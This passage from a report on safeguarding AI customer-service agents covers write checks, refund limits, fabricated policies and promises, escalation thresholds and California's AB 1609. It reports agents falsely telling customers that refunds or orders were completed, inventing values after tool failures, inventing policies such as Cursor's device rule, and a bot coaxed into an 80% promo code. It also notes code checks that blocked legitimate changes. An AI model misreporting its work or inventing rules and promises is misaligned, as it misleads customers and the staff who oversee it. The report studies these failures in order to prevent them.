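Checks that inspect only the tool call miss rules that depend on the rest of the conversation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, count 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy, of which 29 depend on what the customer said or what the agent looked up earlier. They also found that one set of code checks blocked legitimate changes, which lowered the share of airline tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all four attempts from 72% to 58%.

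Their own system has another language model read the whole conversation before each tool call that changes data, which raised that share to 78%. It helped GPT-5.4 much less on retail tasks, where its score rose from 68 to 69 of 114. The system checks only tool calls, so an agent can still promise a refund in a message.

In the study by Sah and colleagues, agents with separate steps for planning and model-based checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the basic agent, and they almost never succeeded on retail tasks after an action was blocked. Larger models may recover better. It is still sensible to put every rule that code can express into code, and to use a checking model only for rules that depend on the conversation.

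A spending limit restricts the damage from errors that get past the other checks. Limits on single refunds are sensible but weak, since a $100 limit would let through every error in Ana's case. A stricter rule caps the total refunded for an item at what the customer paid for it, which would stop the $60 refund for a $48 lamp. The shop also needs a daily limit on the agent's total refunds. If a faulty price list makes the agent refund $12 too much in each of 500 conversations, no single refund looks unusual, but the shop loses $6,000. The drawback of a daily limit is that legitimate refunds wait for a human representative on busy days, such as those after a holiday.

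### Safeguards after the write

Some errors will reach the order anyway, so it helps if the shop can undo them. It might hold a refund for an hour before sending it, or mark an order as "cancellation requested" and let the customer withdraw the request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving the customer an identifier for the action, the policy behind it, its current state, the name of whoever is responsible for reviewing it, and a remedy. With these details, Ana could report the wrong lamp before she posts anything.

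If a cancellation is delayed for an hour, the warehouse may send the parcel, so the shop should stop packing the order at once and delay only the refund. A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. Ana is likely to notice the wrong payment method within the hour, but the $12 may go unnoticed until an accountant finds it.

The last safeguard is to check that the write succeeded. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent errors, gives the example of an agent that tells the user it has submitted an order that is still a draft. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure. A refund tool should therefore return an explicit error when it fails, because an agent can mistake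 an empty response for success.

Sometimes the outcome of an action is unknown, for example if the connection drops after the agent sends a refund request. If the agent tries again, it may refund the customer twice. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment software ignore any request whose number it has already processed. The agent can then repeat the request safely, as long as it uses the same number.

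The agent or the shop's software checks the result by reading the order again. Uddin and colleagues' system, for example, doesn't assume that a write worked, and updates its records only when the agent looks the order up again. This requires one extra read per write. The check should compare the order with the details the customer confirmed, since a refund on order 4392 also counts as a successful write. If Ana confirmed the wrong order without reading the message, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

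When an agent never made the tool call, a different check is needed because there is no change to inspect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agent's tool records are enough to test a claim about completed work. A shop's software can block the agent from telling a customer that it has issued a refund unless the log shows a successful refund call. Where that is impractical, a simple text classifier can select conversations for people to review. In Advani's tests, a classifier that flagged 10% of conversations found 72% of the false claims of success, though half of its flags were false alarms. The best language model found 13% when flagging the same share of conversations.

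Missed actions can remain common even when the other safeguards work. Among the retail runs that failed despite Uddin and colleagues' system, 69.9% of failures were missed actions and 20.0% were wrong arguments. Often the agent had agreed to change several items, met a payment or eligibility problem with one, and transferred the customer to a human without making the changes the policy still allowed. Before a conversation ends or moves to a person, the software should therefore check that each request the customer confirmed has a successful write, and list any that don't. For Ana, that list would include the unpaid $48 refund.

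## Invented policies, promises and order facts

An agent can harm a customer by telling them something false, even if it changes no records. Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations, and for a shop it helps to separate three kinds. An invented policy is a rule that the shop does not have. An unauthorised promise commits the shop to a price, refund or service that it will not provide. An invented order fact is a detail about a particular purchase, such as its delivery date, that the agent states without looking it up.

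### Policies that do not exist

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool, kept getting logged out when they switched devices. One user asked customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the policy did not exist and that Sam was a bot. The story spread among programmers, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that co-founder Michael Truell apologised and partly blamed a bug in how the software managed logins.

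The company was still investigating the bug when Truell replied, so the agent probably had no document that explained the logouts. The correct answer was that support did not yet know the cause. The agent's answer was convincing because a security rule would have explained the logouts well.

The best-known case is older and less clear. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the airline's website that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt booked return flights, applied within a week, and spent months trying to get the money. An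 Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case may not be an example of a language model inventing a policy, though people often cite it as one. The chatbot may have been scripted, in which case somebody at the airline wrote the false answer or failed to update it. The airline would then have a different problem to fix, although the customer loses the same amount either way.

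Missing and outdated documents can both lead a chatbot to make false policy or product claims. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give typical examples of each in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*. When asked about a sunscreen's protection factor, one chatbot adds that the product contains an exclusive "nano-repair technology", because it has no detailed ingredient list. Another tells a customer that an expired coupon is still valid, because the merchant never deleted the promotion. The second chatbot repeated outdated information from the shop's own files, so a better model would probably have made the same mistake.

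### Promises the shop will not keep

A small British online shop used a chatbot to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. According to the owner's account on Reddit, retold by dev.ua in 2026, it worked well for over six months. Then a customer spent an hour talking to it, first getting it to calculate percentages and then asking about discounts on a theoretical order. The chatbot made up a promo code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. The code didn't work. The customer threatened to sue if the order did not arrive, and the owner eventually refunded his money. This is only the owner's account, but it shows how a conversation can push an agent towards a promise, and an angry customer can exert similar pressure.

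False promises also occur in more ordinary business, as with Gong's used-car fee. *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (2026) describes a Toronto man, Zack Giacomelli, who wanted to sell his 2021 BMW back to the dealership because it needed major repairs. The dealership revoked its offer, saying an AI chatbot had generated it by mistake, and later reinstated it.

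Under the Mix-ECom rules, an agent may offer a customer with damaged goods a small settlement payment, up to a limit. The limit is the order's price times a percentage set by the merchant, rounded down to a whole yuan but never below 1 yuan. For a 128-yuan order and a merchant percentage of 5%, the agent can offer up to 6 yuan. If it offers 10, it has promised 4 yuan more than the merchant authorised. The customer cannot spot the error, because the rules forbid the agent to explain the calculation.

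### Order facts that nobody looked up

When a customer asks where a parcel is, an agent can reply without looking up the order that it is on its way. A language model can easily produce this reply because most delivery messages look much the same. The reply will often be right, since most parcels that customers ask about are on their way. When it is, a reviewer who compares it only with the order will see nothing wrong. The reviewer can find the problem by checking the log, which contains no lookup before the reply.

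An agent can also look up the right records and still give a bad answer. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the order software predicts delivery tomorrow, but the carrier's software shows a delay of two to three days. The chatbot includes both in one reply. Each part comes from a record, but the customer doesn't know when to expect the parcel.

The assistant at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, gave customers wrong prices. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that a language model has no access to current prices unless the shop connects it to a live database, and that a weak connection can produce outdated prices. The assistant also rambled about its mother, but those remarks came from a script, which Woolworths removed after customers complained.

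### Matching statements to records

A reviewer or a program can find fabrications by splitting each message into separate claims and looking for a record that supports each one. Suppose a customer asks about a kettle and the agent replies, "Your kettle left our warehouse on Tuesday and will arrive on Friday. We guarantee delivery within three days, so if it's late I'll refund the $6 delivery charge."

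| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle left on Tuesday | Carrier record | Supported |
| It will arrive on Friday | Pickup time plus transit time | Contradicted: transit takes four days, so it will arrive on Saturday |
| The shop guarantees delivery within three days | Policy | Not found: invented policy |
| The agent will refund $6 if the kettle is late | Policy, order notes and scheduled refunds | Not found: unauthorised promise |

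The arrival day may not appear in any record, so the check has to recalculate it. Nothing directly contradicts the agent's claims in the last two rows, so a check for contradictions alone would miss them. The check should also flag claims that have no source.

It helps to compare each claim with both what the agent had read before writing the message and the shop's current records. If the claim matches the records but the agent hadn't read them, the agent guessed correctly. If it matches what the agent read but not the records, the agent's source was out of date.

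One way to check a chatbot's answer without records is to generate several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. Chen and colleagues point out that agreement does not establish accuracy, since models can repeat the same wrong answer. For example, a chatbot that reads an expired coupon from the shop's files will probably repeat it in every answer.

### Do complex rules cause fabrication?

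Zhou and colleagues attribute agents' failures on their benchmark, Mix-ECom, to "hallucination" caused by complex rules. Of the benchmark's 4,799 dialogues, 299 are test tasks and the rest are for training. Its 82 rules cover topics ranging from coupons to perishable goods. To pass a task, an agent must leave the database in exactly the expected state and tell the customer every fact in the answer key. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judges whether the facts appear, and amounts and times must match exactly.

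The table gives the results for agents that reason before each step. In the last column, the agents also use a filter that picks out the relevant rules after each customer message.

| Model | All required facts stated | Database correct | Both | Both, with rule filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 83.3% | 43.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 56.2% | 80.3% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 89.0% | 53.5% | 60.5% |

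The highest score overall was 62.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filter and a plan written in advance. Newer models would probably do better. Five customer-service professionals rated 86% of a sample of 100 test tasks as high quality, so flawed tasks may have caused some of the failures.

The agents had more trouble with what they told customers than with the database, partly because more than half of the tasks require no database change and an agent gets that part right by leaving the database alone. The facts column shows whether an agent stated every required fact, not whether it made anything up. An agent can therefore fail for omitting a fact without inventing any, or pass despite promising a warranty that doesn't exist.

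Zhou and colleagues attributed about 63% of GPT-4o's failures to broken rules, 15% to misread images or videos and 12% to unnecessary transfers to a human. They had no separate category for fabrication. In one of their examples of a broken rule, a customer wants to redirect a parcel that is already in transit. The agent updates the carrier's record but misses the write action that would update the order, so it is wrong when it tells the customer that the address change succeeded.

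In another conversation, a customer sends a photo of a plant with yellow leaves. The agent accepts it as evidence, then says the customer must pay the return postage upfront because the seller provided no shipping insurance. The insurance rule exists, but another rule says customers pay no return postage when the merchant is at fault, so the agent told the customer something false.

The filter's gains of 1.7 to 7.0 percentage points suggest that irrelevant rules distract agents. But the filter also removes old reasoning from the agent's working memory, which may account for some of the gain. Removing every rule cut GPT-4o's score on logistics tasks from 46.7% to 2.2%. A shop should give the agent fewer rules at a time only if it can reliably select the right ones.

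### Who answers for a false statement

Moffatt sued Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but the tribunal replied that customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

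Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The damages were roughly equal to the discount the chatbot had described, which was based on a policy the airline said it didn't have.

The ruling is a limited guide for other companies. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant text, so the ruling does not settle whether well-written terms could protect a company.

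A German court has since gone further, holding that a company would be responsible for its chatbot's false claims even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS, describes a beauty company whose website chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claim. The decision is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

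The German case was about unfair competition, so the association that sued, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, did not have to find a customer who had lost money. Under the judgment, which the association published, the managing directors can be detained if the company violates the order. Such provisions are routine in German injunctions but awkward for a company whose chatbot writes each answer anew. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, sees signs in this and a second case that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website.

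The British discount raises the separate legal question of whether a chatbot can bind a shop to a deal that nobody approved. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses the case in terms of apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a business can be bound if its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that its representative may make the offer. A chatbot with the shop's branding and an official service role might well create that belief. But a customer who spent an hour coaxing it towards 80% off would find it harder than Moffatt did to claim reasonable reliance.

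Official guidance is consistent with the rulings. The China Consumers Association, which treats an AI's answers as part of the business's service, also cites laws that require businesses to give consumers truthful and complete information, according to China Daily. Since August 2, 2026, companies in the European Union have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A support bot that signs its emails "Sam" may break that rule, but disclosing that Sam is an AI would not correct a false policy it gave a customer.

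### What wrong answers do to trust

A European study published in August 2026 tested how shoppers react to false advice from AI. Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest led the work, which is described in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026). The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then gave 590 people from 15 countries a brief story about an AI assistant recommending a product. In some versions the recommendation was accurate, and in others it was false. Those who read the false recommendation scored 4.48 on a measure of how far the service had violated their expectations, compared with 2.18 for those who read the accurate one.

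People tended to trust the assistant less when it violated their expectations. Those who trusted it less also had weaker intentions to use it again or buy the product, and were more willing to complain to others. Once the analysis accounted for trust, the false answer had no significant direct link to these intentions. *AI hallucinations in tourism* found a similar pattern in a study of travel itineraries with 1,004 participants. In the shopping study, a randomly assigned notice about how the system worked did not significantly soften the reaction.

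The participants volunteered online and said what they would do, so the study does not show how many sales a shop would lose. They also knew about the error, because they were told about it in some form or noticed it themselves. A customer who never discovers that a product claim was false may trust the agent as much as before.

Correcting a false answer helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues had participants ask a scripted chatbot about a rice cooker. The chatbot made either two or six false statements, including the offer of a free blender worth 999 yuan. Some participants then received an apology and a correction, presented as coming from a human representative. In the first experiment, with 236 people, the additional errors lowered ratings of the service less when they were corrected. In the second, with 364, the correction eased frustration but did not significantly reduce the discomfort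 of having relied on a source that turned out to be wrong. Participants received the correction within seconds, whereas Moffatt learned the real policy only after flying.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Most useful against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tied to retrieved text | Invented policies | The text is outdated, or the agent misreads it |
| Forced lookups | Invented order facts | The software opens the wrong order, or two records conflict |
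| Fixed wording for promises | Unauthorised promises | The agent makes another promise in its own words |
| Checks before sending | All three | The check misses errors, blocks correct answers or slows replies |

The shop's software can tie answers to retrieved text by searching the policy and product pages for relevant passages and instructing the agent to answer only from them. The agent should name the passage it used so that someone can check it. A link alone is not enough, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted it. CX Today's *Trust Is Broken* notes that even a well-grounded answer can be wrong if the data behind it is stale, so shops also have to delete old documents.

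Forced lookups run automatically, so the model doesn't choose whether to check. For example, when a customer asks about a delivery, the software fetches the carrier's record and adds it to the conversation before the model writes anything. This requires an extra read action, which does little harm. If the customer has several open orders, the agent should ask which one they mean.

Templates suit messages about refunds, discounts and compensation. The shop writes the sentence, and code fills in the amount and sends the message only if the policy allows the promise. For the damaged goods above, code would calculate the 6 yuan. The shop also has to catch promises the agent makes outside these templates. A simple filter could have blocked the British chatbot's message by checking its promo code against the list of valid codes.

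Checking messages before they are sent can catch the remaining errors, but having a second language model read every message is slow and expensive. *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper approach from Amazon, in which simple methods first pick out suspicious product text and a language model then examines it. A shop could do the same with chat messages, using code to verify amounts, dates and promo codes, and a model to read only the messages that state a policy or make a promise.

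The evidence does not show which remedy works best. The people Abbas and colleagues interviewed wanted the shop to fix the cause of the error more than they wanted an apology, but the study did not compare repairs. Mix-ECom's rule filter has been tested, but the results measure task completion rather than fabrications. I would start with forced lookups and fixed wording, because ordinary code can enforce both.

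However a shop blocks false answers, its agent still needs something true to say. If every reply must explain the problem, the agent will have to come up with an explanation for a bug that nobody has diagnosed yet. The shop should let it say that it cannot confirm the cause and has reported the problem, as long as it has actually reported it.

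## Handing the customer to a human

An agent has to recognise which cases need a human representative. If it keeps a case it cannot solve, the customer gets a wrong answer or gives up. Handing over a case it could have solved makes the customer wait unnecessarily and takes up staff time that the shop pays for. Making the agent hand over cases more readily reduces the first error but increases the second, so a shop has to decide how serious each one is.

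### When escalation is worth the money

Let p be the chance that the agent resolves a case correctly, L the cost of a failed attempt, and h the extra cost of human handling. If the agent keeps the case, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it escalates, the cost is h. The agent should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × L > h

which is the same as saying that p is below 1 − h/L.

Suppose human handling costs an extra $5 and a failed attempt costs $40. The agent should then escalate when its chance of success is below 1 − 5/40, or 87.5%. At an 80% chance, keeping the case costs $8 on average, so the agent should escalate, but at 95% the expected cost falls to $2 and it should keep the case.

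The threshold is high because a missed escalation wastes seven times as much money as an unnecessary one. Keeping a hopeless case costs the shop $40 when escalating it would have cost $5, a waste of $35. An unnecessary transfer wastes $5.

A single threshold for the whole shop would be a mistake, since L varies with the request. These figures are also illustrative, with h still at $5:

| Request | Cost of a failed attempt | Escalate if p is below |
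|---|---|---|
| Question about a delivery date | $8 | 0.375 |
| Return of a small item | $40 | 0.875 |
| Refund for a damaged sofa | $500 | 0.99 |

The rule assumes that the human representative always succeeds. If the representative resolves these cases with probability q, the condition becomes (q − p) × L > h. For the small return, a q of 0.95 lowers the threshold from 0.875 to 0.825. On a busy day h may also rise, because the customer has to wait longer.

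### Why p is hard to estimate

The agent could estimate p itself, but language models estimate their own accuracy poorly. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested whether models make a prediction themselves or pass it to a human, given costs for errors and human labour. The models differed widely in how readily they escalated, and neither their size nor their design predicted the difference. Some were overconfident and others underconfident, and a smaller and a larger model of the same family could err in opposite directions. A shop that upgrades its model may therefore get a different escalation rate from the same instructions.

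Telling the models the costs and letting them reason for longer brought their decisions close to the best possible. Training on examples improved the decisions further. But the tasks had two possible answers and fixed, known costs, whereas a shop can only guess at L.

An agent can also do well on ordinary cases and still miss the ones it should escalate. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) built 400 test episodes from 40 healthcare cases. Each case had five versions, each worded two ways. One version was clean, and the other four had missing information, outdated information, conflicting information, or a risk that appeared late. The models, all open-weight (free for anyone to download), were highly accurate on the clean versions but often failed to escalate the others. Some answered despite a contradiction in the records, and others hedged without escalating.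 They handled outdated summaries much better than contradictions, and telling them to be careful about uncertainty sometimes made their performance worse.

Contradictions are also common in shops, such as when the order software and the carrier give different delivery dates. A shop that tests its agent only on orders without such contradictions would overestimate p.

Past conversations give a better but still rough estimate. If the agent correctly resolved 170 of the last 200 claims for a certain kind of damage, p is about 0.85, give or take five percentage points, so the true value could be above or below 0.875. The average also hides differences between claims. The agent might resolve nearly every claim with a clear photo and hardly any without one, in which case the shop should escalate only the claims without one.

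The estimate should also change during the conversation. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as a decision that an agent makes repeatedly while it works, each time comparing the expected loss from continuing with that from handing over. The agent estimates its chance of success from past runs with known outcomes, and the best threshold for handing over changes over time. This is a theoretical result about weaker agents that defer to other agents, but the same reasoning applies to a customer waiting for a person.

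### What L leaves out

An average L can hide rare, large losses. If 99 failures cost $10 each and one costs $3,010, the average is $40, the same as if every failure cost $40. The shop should treat the kind of request that can produce the $3,010 loss separately.

Shops also tend to count only their own losses. When an agent fails to send a customer a $48 refund, the shop is $48 better off until she complains. An L based on the shop's accounts would be negative, and under the rule the agent would never escalate. L has to include the customer's losses from the failure and the business the shop loses when customers leave without complaining.

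A slow handoff can cause harm, since a customer who spends an hour with an AI agent before reaching a person may miss the last day for a return. Other harms, such as an injury from a faulty battery, can't sensibly be assigned a monetary cost per conversation.

### Cases that should go to a person whatever p is

A customer who explicitly asks for a person should get one. Under the τ-bench policy, the agent would not transfer a customer who wants to discuss a simple return with a human, because its tools can handle the return. But refusing the request creates another problem. The agent can state the waiting time and offer to help in the meantime, as long as the customer keeps their place in the queue.

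Safety problems and urgent cases, like that of the family locked out with a baby, should also go straight to a person. Suspected fraud needs a person because the agent's past success rate comes mostly from honest customers, while a fraudster looks for cases the agent handles badly. The agent should stop taking write actions on the account when it escalates, since a fraudster could otherwise complete the fraud while waiting.

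Repeated failure is a reason to escalate because it suggests that the case is hard. Suppose 90% of a shop's cases are easy, with a 98% chance of success on each attempt, and 10% are hard, with a 20% chance. The agent's overall chance on the first attempt is about 90%, so it should try. If it fails, the case is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance on the next attempt drops to about 34%. A shop can set a fixed limit of one or two failed attempts so that the agent doesn't have to estimate these chances itself.

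Ordinary code can count the failures. The customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) records clarifications and requests for a human, then uses fixed rules to decide whether to hand over. This avoids transferring customers every time they use the word "representative". But the record resets when the conversation changes subject, so the count could start again from zero for a customer who fails to get help with a refund and then with an invoice. A shop should keep a separate count for the whole conversation.

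### Waiting until the customer is upset

Anger is a less reliable signal. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an agent that sorts and routes customers in a regulated industry. Automated and human graders agreed only about 60% of the time on subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76–92% on objective criteria.

The software may also detect frustration too late to prevent harm. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. When the AI escalated because it couldn't handle a question, customers gave about the same ratings as those served only by humans, and were about as likely to contact the company again.

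When an algorithm transferred chats because it detected frustration or scepticism, the repeat-contact rate was 6 percentage points higher than in fully human chats, and ratings were 0.928 points lower. Ratings dropped less in chats that human workers joined before the algorithm reacted. The smaller drop may not be due to earlier escalation, because the groups contained different customers. Angry people give low ratings however well a representative treats them, and the workers may have chosen easier cases.

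Customers who never reached a human also rated the service 0.858 points lower. The paper attributes this mainly to the AI's communication style rather than to unsolved problems, so a shop that escalated every conversation with a low predicted rating would send its representatives many customers whose problems the AI had already solved.

### What the human representative needs

The customer should not have to explain everything again after a transfer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for people and agents who share work, passes on a summary, the current status, the next action, any obstacles and the policy rules that apply. For the customer with two lamp orders in the earlier example, suppose the agent has registered the return but could not send the refund. The handover might look like this:

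| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Return the blue lamp from order 4417 and refund $48 to the card |
| Identity | Verified by email address |
| Done | Return registered |
| Not done | Refund: the connection dropped after the request |
| Told the customer | A representative will complete the refund today |
| Rule | The shop allows the refund once the agent has registered the return |
| Next step | Check whether the payment software received the request before sending it again |

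The shop's software should use the log to list the completed and missing actions, since the model might report a refund it never made. The handover should also include any promise the model made to the customer, because a representative who doesn't know about it may contradict it. The representative should be able to open the photos and the full conversation with one click, since no summary contains everything.

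When a case needs only one answer from a human, CHAP lets the agent ask an employee a multiple-choice question and then finish the job itself. If nobody answers in time, a default answer applies. The protocol's example is a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent could ask the customer which one they mean. Asking an employee makes more sense when the shop has to make a decision, such as whether to accept a return one day late. In that case, the default should leave the order unchanged and move no money.

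The protocol also has the agent record why it could not continue, such as missing evidence, conflicting policies, or a lack of authority. If 50 customers a week are sent to human representatives because policies conflict, rewriting the policies will probably help more than changing the threshold.

### Containment targets and vendor pricing

A containment target can override the escalation rule. Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations a week and the rule would send 300 of them to a person. A target of 80% containment allows only 200 escalations, so the agent has to keep 100 cases that should go to a person. If it has a 60% chance of success on these, each one costs an expected $16 instead of the $5 for human handling. The shop saves $500 in human handling but loses $1,600 through failures, and most of that loss is harder to see in the budget than the saving.

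A vendor's prices can have a similar effect. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, so escalation is cheaper for the shop. If the shop saves a $1 agent fee on each transfer, h falls from $5 to $4 and the threshold rises from 0.875 to 0.90.

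The vendor, by contrast, has a financial reason to avoid transfers, since it earns nothing from a case it hands over. This doesn't mean that Zendesk discourages them, and a vendor whose agent keeps customers from reaching a human may lose the contract. But a shop with this pricing should control the escalation settings itself, and the contract should state whether the vendor may charge for a case in which the customer gave up.

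### How accurately agents escalate

Precision is the share of an agent's transfers to a human that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary transfers that the agent made. In the developers' own tests, the agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* scored above 90% on both.

If 100 of a shop's 1,000 conversations need a person, an agent with 90% precision and recall would transfer 90 of them, miss 10 and transfer 10 others unnecessarily. At the earlier prices, the missed transfers would waste $350 and the unnecessary ones $50. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures because an agent that never transferred anyone would be right in 90% of conversations but waste $3,500 by missing 100 transfers.

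A scorer first has to define what counts as escalating to a human. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into small checking programs, checks whether the conversation warranted escalation and whether the agent's last reply escalated it. The agent passes if it escalated a conversation that warranted it or didn't escalate one that did not. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as escalation, and so does telling the customer that a person will be in touch, but giving the customer a phone number, an email address or a link to a general help page does not.

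The check for a transfer is weak because it covers only the agent's reply. An agent that promises a call from a colleague without creating a ticket would pass, even though nobody will call the customer. A shop should check that the case reached a representative's queue, and preferably that somebody answered it.

None of these accuracy figures comes from an online shop, so a shop can't apply them to its own agent. The healthcare tests show that agents can miss many necessary transfers, and the regulated-industry tests show that a purpose-built agent can catch most of them.

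### California's right to a human representative

From January 1, 2027, large businesses will have less freedom under AB 1609 to set their own threshold for handing California customers to a human. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2026, as Chapter 733 of that year's statutes. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text, which uses "customer service agent" to mean a person, not an AI system.

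The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally that provide goods and services to customers. A customer is a natural person whose account address is in California, even if they are elsewhere at the time. The law does not cover free services, hospitals' healthcare communications, consumer reporting agencies, certain regulated utility services, or lines reserved for employees or other businesses.

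During its regular business hours, a covered business must let customers ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. A menu option, a typed command or a spoken request is enough. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request
- offer a specific appointment within one business day.

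The 15-minute limit is less strict than it sounds, because a business could offer every customer an appointment for the next day. It doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Once a person has answered, the business must try to keep each further wait below 15 minutes and the total below an hour. The business may not present a chatbot as a human, and must tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot if they are likely to be misled.

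The statute sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Secondary sources disagree on the amount, with PYMNTS giving up to $5,000 per violation and GovBuddy's own summary giving up to $10,000. The statute does not say what counts as a single violation. If each unanswered customer counted as one, 1,000 of them could cost a business up to $9,995,000.

Only a public prosecutor can bring a case under this law, so customers cannot sue. A business meets the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards "designed and intended to achieve compliance". Outages, emergencies and other events beyond the business's reasonable control also excuse it.

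For a covered shop, the 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a human. The text has no exception that lets the agent try to solve the problem first, so an agent that asks three more questions before transferring the customer uses up part of that time.

### The arguments over the law

A trade union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored the law. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes a coalition of unions arguing that chatbots replace qualified workers, get stuck in loops and keep customers away from their jobs for hours. In Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), Zbur, who wrote the bill, said that technology should make life easier rather than trap consumers. The unions' members would presumably do some of the work that the law creates, but customers'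 own complaints about being unable to reach a human also support the argument.

Half of Gartner's respondents found that generative AI made service easier, so the committee's analysis exaggerates when it says that "everybody hates" generative AI chatbots. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) was more balanced, describing both the benefit of quick answers at any hour and the "chatbot purgatory" of endless automated replies.

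The Senate analysis also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. Only 16% of those willing to wait, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more, so a 15-minute wait is longer than most of them said they would accept.

Many of the objections concerned an earlier draft. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that the bill originally gave businesses five minutes and required some of them to offer telephone service. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed that version. CalChamber (2026) argued that time limits would rush employees and endanger customers' data. It gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate. The company has to verify the caller's identity and authority before it transfers any money.

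By June the limit was 15 minutes, but CalChamber (2026) still feared that companies could no longer put urgent or suspicious cases first. It also asked whether any employee could meet the requirement or only one who could solve the problem. The final text requires only a person who provides customer service or support, so a company appears to comply if an employee answers within 15 minutes and then transfers the customer to a specialist. The appointment option addresses much of the concern about urgent cases, because a business can connect a fraud victim immediately and book a less urgent caller for the next morning.

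The legislature also accepted the groups' requests to determine residence by account address and to list outages and emergency power shutoffs as excuses. It did not accept their proposal for fines of $2,500 and $5,000, with notice and a chance to correct the first violation. An earlier draft would have punished only a "pattern or practice" of violations, but under the final law a single violation can be punished.

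InternetWorks, an industry group quoted in the Senate analysis, warned that offering a chatbot to a few users could force a company to provide human support to all its users, which might lead companies to choose static help pages instead. The final law weakens this objection because it excludes free services and applies to large businesses whether or not they use a chatbot. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) objected to the bill's effect on services for other businesses. BSA's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledged that such services were not the intended target, and the final law exempts lines used solely for them.

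In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, pointed out that the draft did not require companies to log or report response times, so prosecutors would have to rely on complaints to show that a company was too slow. Of the objections to the draft, this one best fits the final law, which does not require such logs either and drops the complaint process that the draft would have made companies run.

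The foundation proposed judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, whoever resolves them. This standard is closer to what customers want, but resolution is harder to verify than waiting time, which customers can measure themselves.

### Food delivery, Spain and other rules

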